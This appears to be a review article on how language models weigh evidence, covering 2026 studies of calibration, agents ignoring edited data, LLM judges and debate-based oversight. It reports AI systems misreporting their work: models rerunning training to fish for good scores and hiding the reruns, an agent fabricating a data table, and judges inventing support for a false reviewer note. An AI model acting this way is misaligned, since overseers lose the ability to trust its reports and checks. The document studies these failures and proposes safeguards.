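Some of this overreaction is probably noise, because the models that write their probabilities gave only one answer at each step, and such answers vary at random. But noise can't explain all of it, because the Ibis0 classifier always gives the same answer to the same prompt, and its slope was still only 0.41.

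People also overreact to weak evidence, and most of the evidence in this study was weak. In the drug field, for example, 88% of the results were inconclusive. The study doesn't report separate slopes for weak and strong results, so we can't tell from it whether the models share the human pattern.

A model can overreact to each result and still learn little from all of them, because its swings partly cancel. After 16 results, Qwen3 without reasoning had moved an average of 4.4 decibans towards the truth, and the Ibis0 classifier had moved 3.7. Opus 5 had moved only 1.4, enough to raise a 50% belief in the truth to 58%. On gene dependency, neither Opus 5 nor GPT-5.6-Sol showed a clear gain from the evidence.

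The models usually identified which way a result pointed but were worse at judging its relevance. Biologists had ranked the kinds of evidence in each field by relevance, for example from results for the same drug in other cells down to results for an unrelated drug. Among the trained models, Ibis0 without reasoning matched this ranking best, but the correlation between its updates and the ranking was only 0.18 to 0.37, depending on the field. All the models gave too little weight to evidence from drugs that work in the same way as the one in question. Opus 5 gave too much weight to summaries of a drug's overall effect on the cells, compared with measurements of the gene itself. The biologists' ranking may be partly wrong, particularly where all the models disagree with it in the same way.

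The order of the evidence had little effect. The researchers placed one strong supporting result first, fourth, seventh or tenth in a sequence of ten, with the other nine neutral. The largest effect was in the Ibis0 classifier, which ended up 1 deciban higher when the strong result came first, equivalent to a rise from 50% to 56%. Opus 5 favoured later evidence, by about a quarter as much, and GPT-5.6-Sol showed no clear effect.

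Models had more trouble with conflicting results. The researchers showed them a supporting result, an invented result of equal size in the opposite direction, and then both together. The combined update should equal the sum of the two separate updates. It differed from that sum by 7.5 decibans in Qwen3 without reasoning and 4.2 in the classifier, compared with 1.6 in Opus 5 and 0.3 in GPT-5.6-Sol. The model with the best Brier score was among the least consistent.

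### What did training on outcomes teach?

The researchers trained two of the Ibis0 models by rewarding them for stating probabilities with low Brier scores. The third, the classifier, outputs a number directly instead of writing one. Training improved both calibration and ranking, and the version without reasoning was the only model whose slope was statistically compatible with 1. (It also left its probability unchanged after 68% of results, and the slope ignores those cases.)

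The trained model scored slightly worse with written reasoning. In these problems, the model has to estimate the likelihoods, whereas they were stated in the problems where reasoning made a large difference.

What the model learned in one field was also of limited use in others. When the researchers trained classifiers on two fields and tested them on the third, the classifiers kept 58% to 86% of the improvement in calibration, but essentially none of the improvement in telling true hypotheses from false ones. Because half of the hypotheses in every field were true by design, much of the calibration improvement that carried over may have come from learning that proportion.

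A conventional statistical model trained on the numbers from the drug experiments, without the names of any genes, drugs or cells, got a Brier score of 0.221 in that field (lower is better). The Ibis0 classifier got 0.206, and Opus 5 got 0.223 even after correction. A laboratory with thousands of past results may not need a language model for this job.

Better beliefs should also help with choosing experiments. The researchers gave a program 16 candidate experiments, had one model simulate a positive and a negative outcome for each, and used Ibis0 to work out which experiment would reduce uncertainty most. The first experiment chosen this way removed 0.155 bits of uncertainty on average, about as much as moving from 50% to 73% or 27%. When the researchers asked models to pick directly, the best model's choices removed 0.062 bits, about as much as moving from 50% to 65% or 35%.

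The comparison favours the program, because Ibis0 both guided the choice of experiment and measured the uncertainty afterwards. Measured by how quickly the probability of the right answer rose, the program was only slightly ahead of Opus 5. Ibis0 did no better than other models when asked directly which experiment to run, so the gain came from doing the calculation.

Some systems use a model's changes of belief to decide what to investigate. AutoDiscovery searches a dataset for hypotheses whose test results change a language model's belief a lot, which it counts as surprising. Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, point out that the system asks for each prior belief without taking its earlier discoveries into account, so it can count the same discovery as surprising again and again. Experts judged that earlier findings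 already largely implied 13 of 44 surprising results in neuroscience and 8 of 32 in social science.

In a run of 200 hypotheses, the number of surprises fell from about 85 to 53 when GPT-5-mini was shown the 25 most similar earlier findings before giving its prior. This corrects for forgetting earlier findings, but not for overreacting to new ones. A model that jumps from 50% to 91% on evidence that justifies only 57% will report a discovery when its belief should barely have changed.

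### Did the answer come from the data?

A model can also score well without using the evidence. On genetic variants, the Ibis0 classifier assigned the right answer an average probability of 73% before it saw any results, and seeing all 16 results raised that by only 5 percentage points.

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, tested this directly in October by editing the data. Their 18 main questions come from a benchmark in which AI agents analyse measurements of gene activity in individual cells and answer multiple-choice questions. They made three further versions of each dataset:

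- a harmless version, with the cells and genes shuffled and their identifiers renamed
- a version without the evidence for the correct answer
- a version in which the evidence pointed to a different answer

Harmless edits changed the agents' answers no more often than rerunning the agents did. The other edits should have changed the answers, but often didn't. In one run, the researchers had deleted the gene that identifies a type of cell found in blood vessels. The agent noticed that the gene was missing, chose it anyway as "the only option left", and got full marks.

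The table's last column shows how often an agent answered correctly, responded when the evidence was removed, and also followed the evidence when it was reversed.

| Model | Correct with data | Correct without data | Followed reversed evidence | Met all three conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
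| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |

The three Claude models averaged 95% with data, 83% without, and 41% on the combined measure. Haiku, the weakest of the five, did best on that measure, partly because when the evidence disappeared, it often switched answers without saying that anything was missing. If we count only runs in which the agent said that evidence was missing, every agent's score falls to between 17% and 28%.

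The combined measure is rather strict. An agent that loses the evidence for one answer can still use the remaining data to rule out the others, which is a sound way to answer a multiple-choice question. About a fifth of the correct runs fitted this pattern. With only 18 questions, the differences between models are uncertain.

Reversed evidence is a fairer test, but some resistance to it is still reasonable. Suppose a scientist is 99.9% sure of a textbook fact, and a dataset contradicts it. If there is a 1% chance that someone mixed up the labels, the contradiction provides about 20 decibans of evidence against a prior of 30, and the scientist should still be 91% sure of the textbook fact. But these questions were about the dataset, and most runs that kept the old answer contained no mention of a conflict. The results were little better for reversals that looked biologically ordinary, such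 as a change in the proportions of cell types, which 67% of runs followed.

To test whether prior knowledge was the cause, Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the tasks. The Claude agents' accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, close to guessing, but their accuracy with data barely changed, so they had been able to analyze the data all along. With the codes, they followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%.

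This helps to explain why the same kind of model can underreact to evidence in one study and overreact in another. EDB-Bio leaves out the best-known genetic associations and other easy cases, so models had less to recall, and they overreacted to each result. In the edited datasets, models could usually recall the textbook answer, and they underreacted to the data. The two tasks differ in many other ways, but hiding the names in the edited datasets changed little except the agents' prior knowledge, and the underreaction mostly disappeared.

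Language model graders didn't catch the problem. Zhang and Li had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6-Sol grade the runs using the question, the original answer key and a shortened record of the analysis. In pairs of runs where one followed the reversed evidence and the other didn't, Opus 5.5 preferred the one that followed it only 12% of the time, and GPT-5.6-Sol 10%. Nobody had told the graders that the data had changed, so they did what the key implied. When the researchers asked them to check whether each answer was grounded in the data, rather than whether it matched the key, the figure rose above 70%.

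The agents' own reports were more informative than the grades. After a reversal, agents reported that the data fully supported their answer in 84% of the runs that followed the evidence, but in only 13% of the runs that kept the old answer.

### Evidence ignored along the way

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, April 2026) examined the reasoning itself. The researchers ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight areas, from setting up molecular simulations to identifying the ions in a solution. A language model labelled each step of an agent's written record as, for example, stating a hypothesis, testing it or updating a belief, and marked which steps depended on which. The researchers then searched these records for patterns.

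| Pattern | Share of records |
|---|---|
| Gathered a result and carried on without using it | 68% |
| Stated a hypothesis without designing a test for it | 53% |
| Never updated a belief | 71% |
| Revised a belief because evidence refuted it | 26% |
| Used several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% |

Some of the behaviour behind these figures may be harmless. Agents ignored evidence most often (82%) in routine tasks such as setting up a simulation, where a result may only confirm that a step worked. The rate was 60% in tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses. An agent also has nothing to revise if its first hypothesis is right. Working scientists leave many results unused too, and without human figures for the same tasks, nobody can say whether 26% is low.

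Another weakness is that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the labelling and was also one of the three models tested. The others were GPT-4o, from 2024, and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, from 2025, so none of the three is close to the best models of late 2026. A written record may also leave out what decided an answer, so a model could use a result without mentioning it.

The study's findings on reliability don't depend on the labels. When an agent had to identify molecules from their spectra or ions from chemical tests, its chance of succeeding on all of four to six attempts was below 5%. Giving it the first steps of a successful run didn't help, and it improved only when given nearly the whole solution. Switching between two kinds of software for managing the agent's tools and prompts made little difference compared with switching models.

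### Whole research tasks

The newest models have done better on realistic work, but still not well enough. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own staff's jobs and grades them by the standard it expects of employees. In October 2026, six models attempted 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led, each averaging 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

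In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested these two newer models and four others. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, and no model met the employee standard on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

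A model that relies on its first attempt may be failing to look for contrary evidence, like models that test only triples that fit their own rule. The cause could also be a lack of effort or taste. Grades for finished work can't separate these causes, so Epoch's results show that the work needs checking, but not how much of the problem comes from weighing evidence badly.

### When a machine can check the result

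How much harm biased weighing of evidence does depends on how the result is checked. Formal proofs are the safest case. A proof checker is a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language, regardless of how confident the author was. A model that greatly overrates its first idea may waste a week on it, but the checker will reject any false step. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim they meant to prove, and the model's judgement still affects which theorems it tries to prove.

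Measured results offer less protection because measurements vary by chance. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol 3,000 hours of computing each to invent a better way to train language models. They compared the results with a recent human-developed technique that neither model had seen. Sol's best method achieved about 15% of that technique's improvement after adjusting for its slower training, and Fable 5's achieved none.

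Both models still reported success. They had repeated nearly identical training runs many times, which makes a good score by chance more likely. In its working notes, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol omitted its own reruns entirely.

Reporting only the best of several runs can greatly weaken the evidence that a success provides. Suppose a useful method has an 80% chance of beating the baseline by a given margin in a single run, and a useless one has a 5% chance. One success then has a likelihood ratio of 16, or 12 decibans. If the model made ten independent runs and reported only the best, a useful method would almost certainly reach that margin, but a useless one would also reach it 40% of the time. The ratio falls to 2.5, or 4 decibans. A reader who doesn't know about the other nine runs will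 greatly overestimate the strength of the evidence, even if every number in the report is accurate.

An explanation in biology or economics often has no quick check of either kind. If a model concludes that a gene causes a disease, the next test may take years, and any misreading of the evidence may affect which test researchers choose to run.

### What a research team can do now

For a team that already uses models to read results or analyse data, these precautions are fairly cheap:

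- **Trust rankings before probabilities.** An AUROC of 0.75 is good enough to help decide which hypotheses to look at first. Before using the percentages, collect past cases in the same field with known outcomes and fit the two-number correction. The EDB-Bio researchers fitted it on about 1,000 cases per field, though two numbers probably need fewer. Fit it again if the share of true hypotheses changes.
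- **Reverse the evidence in a copy of the data.** Take a question with a known answer, swap the relevant labels and run the agent again. If the answer stays the same, the agent isn't relying on the data. The edited file has to be clean, because one of Zhang and Li's agents discovered a swap from an old file name stored inside a compressed file.
- **Hide names that the analysis doesn't need.** Codes for genes, drugs or companies remove much of the temptation to answer from memory. Restore the names afterwards, when background knowledge is useful for judging whether the result makes sense.
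- **Allow "the data are insufficient" as an answer.** In Zhang and Li's tests, this option more than halved the credit that Claude agents got for the old answer after its evidence had disappeared, and it didn't reduce accuracy on intact data. It didn't help with reversed evidence, so also ask whether the data support the answer.
- **Record every run automatically.** The agent shouldn't control the log, and its report should state how many attempts it made. Repeat the winning method on fresh runs before believing the improvement.
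- **Keep the evidence in order.** Save the model's probability before it sees new data, show it related earlier findings, and group papers by study so that it doesn't count one trial twice. Ask for an experiment that could prove the favoured hypothesis wrong.

Expert time is best spent on conclusions that no program can check and that would be expensive to act on if they were wrong.

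## Can models be trusted to judge the work of other AI systems?

An LLM judge is a language model that grades the output of another AI system. It may score an essay, choose the better of two answers or decide whether a coding agent completed its task. Companies use judges because AI systems produce more work than people can read, and much of it takes an expert to check. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) lists uses including moderating content, settling disagreements between agents and deciding whether a draft needs another revision.

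Judges also supply rewards in training. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that rewarding a wrong answer does more harm than failing to reward a right one, because the system learns to give more answers like the wrong one.

A judge has to combine its estimate of how often such work fails with what it finds on inspection and sometimes with other people's opinions. Even if it does this well, it can still reward the wrong thing, as graders did in Zhang and Li's experiment when they preferred agents that ignored changed data.

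The order of two answers can affect which one a judge picks. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Lianmin Zheng and colleagues, in which strong judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time but also favoured their own answers and were influenced by an answer's position and length. Suppose a judge picks the first answer 80% of the time when it is better and 40% of the time when it is worse. Picking the first answer then gives a likelihood ratio of 2 in its favour, and picking the second gives a ratio of 3 in favour of the second. The usual precaution is to ask again with the answers swapped. If the judge picks whichever answer comes first both times, the two choices cancel out.

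### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 1% of an agent's runs contain a serious fault, and a judge flags 90% of the faulty runs and 5% of the sound ones. In 10,000 runs, it flags 90 of the 100 faulty runs and 495 of the 9,900 sound ones. Only 90 of the 585 flagged runs are faulty, or about 15%. In odds:

(0.90 / 0.05) × (1 / 99) = 2 / 11

A flag provides 12.6 decibans of evidence for a fault, but the prior is 20 decibans against one, so a flagged run is still probably sound. The judge is still useful, since only 10 of the 9,415 runs it doesn't flag are faulty. But a developer who tests it on equal numbers of faulty and sound runs will find that 95% of its flags are correct, and may wrongly expect the same in use. An LLM judge might also fail to notice when someone else ignores a base rate, since GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave low ratings to a person who relied on one.

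A second judge can help if its errors are independent of the first judge's. A second flag then multiplies the odds by 18 again and raises the probability of a fault from 15% to 77%. If the second judge just repeats the first verdict, the probability stays at 15%. The value of a second opinion therefore depends on whether the second judge is shown the first verdict and how much that influences it.

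### What one false note can do

Some AI judges can run code, query databases and inspect files, as well as read a record of what an agent did. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested in November whether these abilities protect judges from being swayed by someone else's mistaken opinion. Four judges graded about 980 agent runs from five datasets, covering databases, file systems, web research, command-line tasks and software bugs. The datasets included independent checks of whether the agent had succeeded.

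Each judge graded each run three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then repeated the grading with a short note from an earlier reviewer that contradicted that verdict without giving evidence. The table pools all the runs.

| Judge | Accuracy without note | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected | Accuracy with note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76% | 38% | 65% | 62% |
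| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75% | 11% | 33% | 75% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72% | 24% | 46% | 68% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 71% | 28% | 42% | 63% |

Opus was the most accurate judge without the note and the least accurate with it. If the note had appeared only when it was false, Opus's accuracy would have fallen to 47%. The note overturned 40% of Opus's correct verdicts when the five datasets are weighted equally instead of pooling the runs. For individual judges and datasets, this share ranged from 3% for Sonnet on software bugs to 77% for Qwen on databases, although the 77% is based on only 47 verdicts. Sonnet may have had an unfair advantage because it had produced the software and command-line runs itself and may have favoured its own work.

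To find out why judges changed correct verdicts, the researchers had three models compare each judge's reasoning with and without the note. They sorted the failures into three types:

- Over-trust: the judge reaches the right conclusion, then adopts the reviewer's. In one case, a judge confirmed that an agent had moved all 200 customer records to a new database. Without the note, it passed the run with 99% confidence. With the note, it made the same checks, acknowledged that they showed success and failed the run with 70% confidence.
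- Hallucination: the judge invents support for the reviewer's verdict. After confirming that an agent had sorted nine files correctly, one judge failed the run because the files were supposedly in the wrong copy of the folder.
- Under-investigation: the judge stops looking too soon. An agent that should have analysed about 240,000 salary records had made up a table of 12. Without a note, the judge found the real records and gave the work 25 out of 100 for completeness. After reading that the work was complete, it looked only at the 12 rows and gave it 95.

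Over-trust accounted for 67% of these failures in Sonnet and 75% in Opus, while the other two judges' failures were more evenly spread. These shares cover both graded assessments of quality and pass-or-fail verdicts. For pass-or-fail verdicts alone, over-trust accounted for 46% of failures across all four judges and hallucination for 33%. A weakness of the classification is that Opus, one of the judges being assessed, was also one of the three models that sorted the failures and had the deciding vote when all three disagreed.

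The Claude judges were somewhat more likely to abandon a correct verdict after taking more steps to investigate, while the other two judges were less likely to. But the researchers didn't control the number of steps, and difficult runs probably take longer to check and also leave a judge less confident in its verdict. The result therefore doesn't show that more checking made the Claude judges worse.

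### When should a judge defer?

The judges could not have known that the note was false, and a reviewer's opinion is evidence. Suppose a judge's own check leaves odds of 99 to 1 that a run succeeded, and a reviewer who is right 80% of the time disagrees. The reviewer's opinion has a likelihood ratio of 4 against success, which lowers the odds to about 25 to 1, so the judge should still be 96% sure of success. Even if the reviewer is right 95% of the time, the judge should be 84% sure.

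In the database example, the judge went from 99% confident of success to 70% confident of failure. That shift would be reasonable only if the reviewer was right about 99.6% of the time and its errors were independent of the judge's.

Deferring is easier to defend if the judge's confidence is unreliable. Opus was right 76% of the time without the note. If it couldn't tell its good verdicts from its bad ones, it should be about 76% confident in each. A contrary opinion from a reviewer who is right 80% of the time should lower that to 45%, and Opus would be right to switch. A high rate of overturned verdicts therefore doesn't prove that a judge is irrational. However, Opus could partly tell its good verdicts from its bad ones, since it gave up wrong verdicts much more readily than correct ones. The cases of over-trust are the best evidence of a mistake, particularly when the judge had already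 counted the records.

Brown and colleagues tried several remedies on Sonnet. In these tests, without a remedy, the note led Sonnet to overturn 18% of its correct verdicts and correct 30% of its wrong ones. Telling Sonnet to reach its own conclusion and not defer to earlier reviews reduced these figures to 5% and 12%. Making it cite evidence for each requirement reduced them only to 16% and 19%.

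Losing some of those corrections may be acceptable, because in many cases the judge learned nothing new and just adopted a note that happened to be right. But about a third of the corrections across the four judges came from better investigation. In one run, an agent had claimed that a film was on the director Ari Aster's published list of picks. The website blocked the judge, which accepted the claim when it had no note. Given a note that the work was incomplete, the judge found an archived copy of the list and saw that the film wasn't on it.

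A developer can keep the benefit of a second opinion by hiding the first verdict until the second judge has finished. If the second judge in the false-alarm example sees the first one's flag and changes 40% of its correct "sound" verdicts to flags, it will flag 43% of the sound runs that the first judge flagged, instead of 5%. The probability of a fault after two flags will then be below 30%, compared with 77% if the flags were independent.

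### Earlier scores as anchors

In August 2026, Kapetanovic and colleagues tested whether seeing an earlier score affects the score a judge gives. Eight judges scored 20 texts from 0 to 5, where 4 or more meant acceptance. They saw each text alone or with a label that called it a revision and gave an attempt number and a previous score. The researchers picked the previous score at random from scores below 4, so it was unrelated to the text's quality. The table shows how adding the label changed the results.

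| Judge | Change in average score | Change in acceptance rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

The fall in scores was statistically significant for every judge except Llama-3.1-8B, though it was tiny for Llama-3.3-70B. Some drop could be reasonable, because the judges didn't know the previous scores were random, and a poor earlier draft is weak evidence that the revision is poor too. But a judge that uses the score as evidence should lower its own score more after a 1.0 than after a 3.9. When GPT-4.1 scored one piece of creative writing, the drop was about the same for both, though lower previous scores caused larger drops when it scored a summary.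 The experiment didn't test the previous score by itself, so the label and the attempt number may also have caused some of the drop.

A second experiment used 441 messages that people had sorted into three categories for a company's compliance system. An older model had misclassified 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors when it saw only the message, but only 11.3% when it also saw the wrong label. On the remaining 219 messages, adding a wrong label lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%.

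The researchers tried two remedies with GPT-4.1, telling it to reason through each criterion before scoring or warning it to ignore earlier scores. Neither helped on the one scoring task they tested, where the earlier score lowered the model's rating by 0.43 points with the original prompt, 0.63 with step-by-step reasoning and 0.46 with the warning. The warning worked better on the company's messages. With it, accuracy was 74.4% whether or not the model saw the wrong label, although 4.3% of initially correct answers still changed to the label shown, compared with 10.2% under the original prompt.

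Leaving earlier scores out of the judge's prompt avoids the problem. If the judge does see an earlier score, averaging the two scores as if they were independent counts the earlier opinion twice, even if the judge gave it exactly the right weight.

### Debate and the judge's prior beliefs

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two copies of a strong model argue for different answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. The judge only has to follow the arguments, not solve the problem. The method works only if it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. If false answers sounded as convincing as true ones, a debate would have a likelihood ratio of 1, and the judge should keep its original belief.

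Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) argue in *Confirmation bias* that the judge's own expectations threaten this method. Ideally, the judge would have no opinion and wouldn't know which answer the system prefers. In practice, the judge may see or guess the system's answer, and probably expects a system worth evaluating to be competent. The judge may therefore accept arguments for that answer too easily. This does little harm when the system is right, but when it is wrong, the judge could miss the errors that supervision is meant to catch.

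Their first experiment tested a simpler method than a full debate. They asked 192 people four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave a probability for each of two answers, questioned GPT-3.5 and then answered again. They knew the model was usually right, and its initial answer was right for exactly three of the four questions. Half the participants also read arguments for both answers before the conversation.

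Afterwards, participants were right 71% of the time, less often than if they had copied the model's initial answers. Reading both arguments made no clear difference overall, but it improved accuracy when the model was wrong. It also led to worse Brier scores.

This experiment is weak evidence of confirmation bias. An answer from a source that is right three quarters of the time gives someone with no other information 4.8 decibans of evidence. Participants moved towards the model's answer by an average of 6.6 decibans when it was right and 3.5 when it was wrong. They didn't follow the model blindly, but they couldn't identify its mistakes well enough to be more accurate than it was. A second experiment fits the argument better, because people who checked GPT-4's answers online became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong.

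### People gained more consistently than models

In October, Carro, Mester and colleagues tested debate on judges whose beliefs were known (*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, 2026). Their five experiments with people included 507 participants after exclusions. In one, 92 people each answered a question, read a debate about it and answered again, without discussing it with anyone. Each question offered a true and a false statement about a technology, and the false one fitted a more general false belief. For example, someone who thinks nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft will probably also reject the claim that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. About half the participants held the false general belief for their topic.

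Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each took three turns arguing for one of the two statements. The participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, as 19 people corrected a wrong answer and 4 abandoned a right one. Among those with the false general belief, accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, so debate reduced the influence of that belief, but the group still did worse than chance.

Another 80 people questioned a single adviser whom the researchers had assigned one of the two statements. Of these, 16 corrected a wrong answer and 18 abandoned a right one, yet their average confidence rose from 57% to 73%. The debate group started out less accurate, so it had more errors to correct, but that doesn't explain why so few of its members abandoned right answers.

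The researchers also grouped people's answers in threes and took majority votes, which were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting the votes by confidence raised the post-debate figure to 65.3%. Discussing the question after reading the debate did not make people more accurate.

Model judges had mixed results. The table shows six of the eight models tested without an assigned belief.

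| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically clear. The stronger models already knew most of the answers, so they had less to learn from debate than people did. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers instructed models to hold true or false general beliefs. Among judges assigned the false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, while GPT-5.2's fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. But an instructed belief is different from a prior. The prompt told models to answer from the assigned perspective and also to change their minds if the arguments were strong enough, so a model that didn't change its mind may just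 have been following the first instruction.

Adding more copies of a judge didn't solve the problem. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to agree on an answer after a debate, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Without that requirement, a judge that disagreed with the other two changed its answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. Panels of seven judges drawn from different models did improve with discussion, from 58.3% to 64.3% accuracy. These judges also had different personas, so the variety of models may not explain all of the gain.

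### Why debate helped in other studies

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports that both human and model judges did better with debate than with a single adviser. Two GPT-4o debaters argued about COVID-19 claims and could cite reference sources. Human judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate, while the accuracy of those who heard a single adviser went from 61.4% to 60.0%. With debate, the small model Qwen-2.5-7B reached 70.7%, 19 points higher than with the adviser. GPT-4o reached 69.8% as a judge, or 78.5% when it played people with particular backgrounds and beliefs and the debaters knew whom it was playing.

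However, the adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge that always believed it would score 50%. Beating that score is easier than improving on a well-informed judge's own answer, which was the test in Carro and colleagues' experiment.

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues used a stricter comparison, in which the adviser defended an answer it had worked out itself. For the debate, they added a critic that could agree or disagree with the answer. The judge, a weaker model, saw the whole problem and decided whether the answer was correct. The tasks were programming problems and ARC-AGI-2 visual puzzles.

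Debate helped in three of five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge. In those pairings, the judges' macro-F1 score, which gives equal importance to identifying correct and incorrect answers, rose by 14 to 16 points, although one gain shrank to 7 under a simpler prompt. The share of wrong answers they accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and later rebuttals made no measurable difference.

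| Study | Who chose the sides? | What could the debaters add? | Debate compared with | Result for model judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Researchers | Evidence from reference sources | Adviser with an assigned side | Better for every type of judge |
| Elasky and colleagues | The models | A stronger model's check | Adviser defending its own answer | Better in three of five pairings |
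| Carro and colleagues | Researchers | Arguments alone | The judge's earlier answer | One clear gain and one clear loss among eight models |

A model's choice of side can itself be evidence. If researchers assign the sides, a debater's support for an answer has a likelihood ratio of 1, and only the content of its argument counts. If a critic is free to agree or disagree and is right 80% of the time, its disagreement provides 6 decibans of evidence before it gives any reasons. Elasky's judges therefore received a stronger model's opinion as well as its arguments. In the three successful pairings, the judges with a critic scored within 3 points of the critic itself, so they had gained most of the benefit available from its opinion.

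The benefit of debate also depends on what information the judge has. Carro's and Elasky's groups both describe a 2024 study by Akbir Khan and colleagues, which found that debate helped when the debaters could quote a text that the judge couldn't see. Zachary Kenton and colleagues found weaker and less consistent benefits that year when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

In Elasky's two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising correct answers. The judges also checked less for themselves when a critic was present. Without a critic, gpt-oss-20B had checked 67–82% of its correct verdicts for itself, compared with 16–31% with one. Like the judges that trusted a reviewer's note, it relied less on its own investigation when it had another party's opinion.

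Elasky and colleagues recommend testing for both problems on cases with known answers before using debate. The critic should be better than the judge working alone, and the judge should check the critic's claims. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and a program could verify every answer in their tasks. Nobody yet knows whether the same test would predict success on a research plan or an essay, where the critic's objections are much harder to check.
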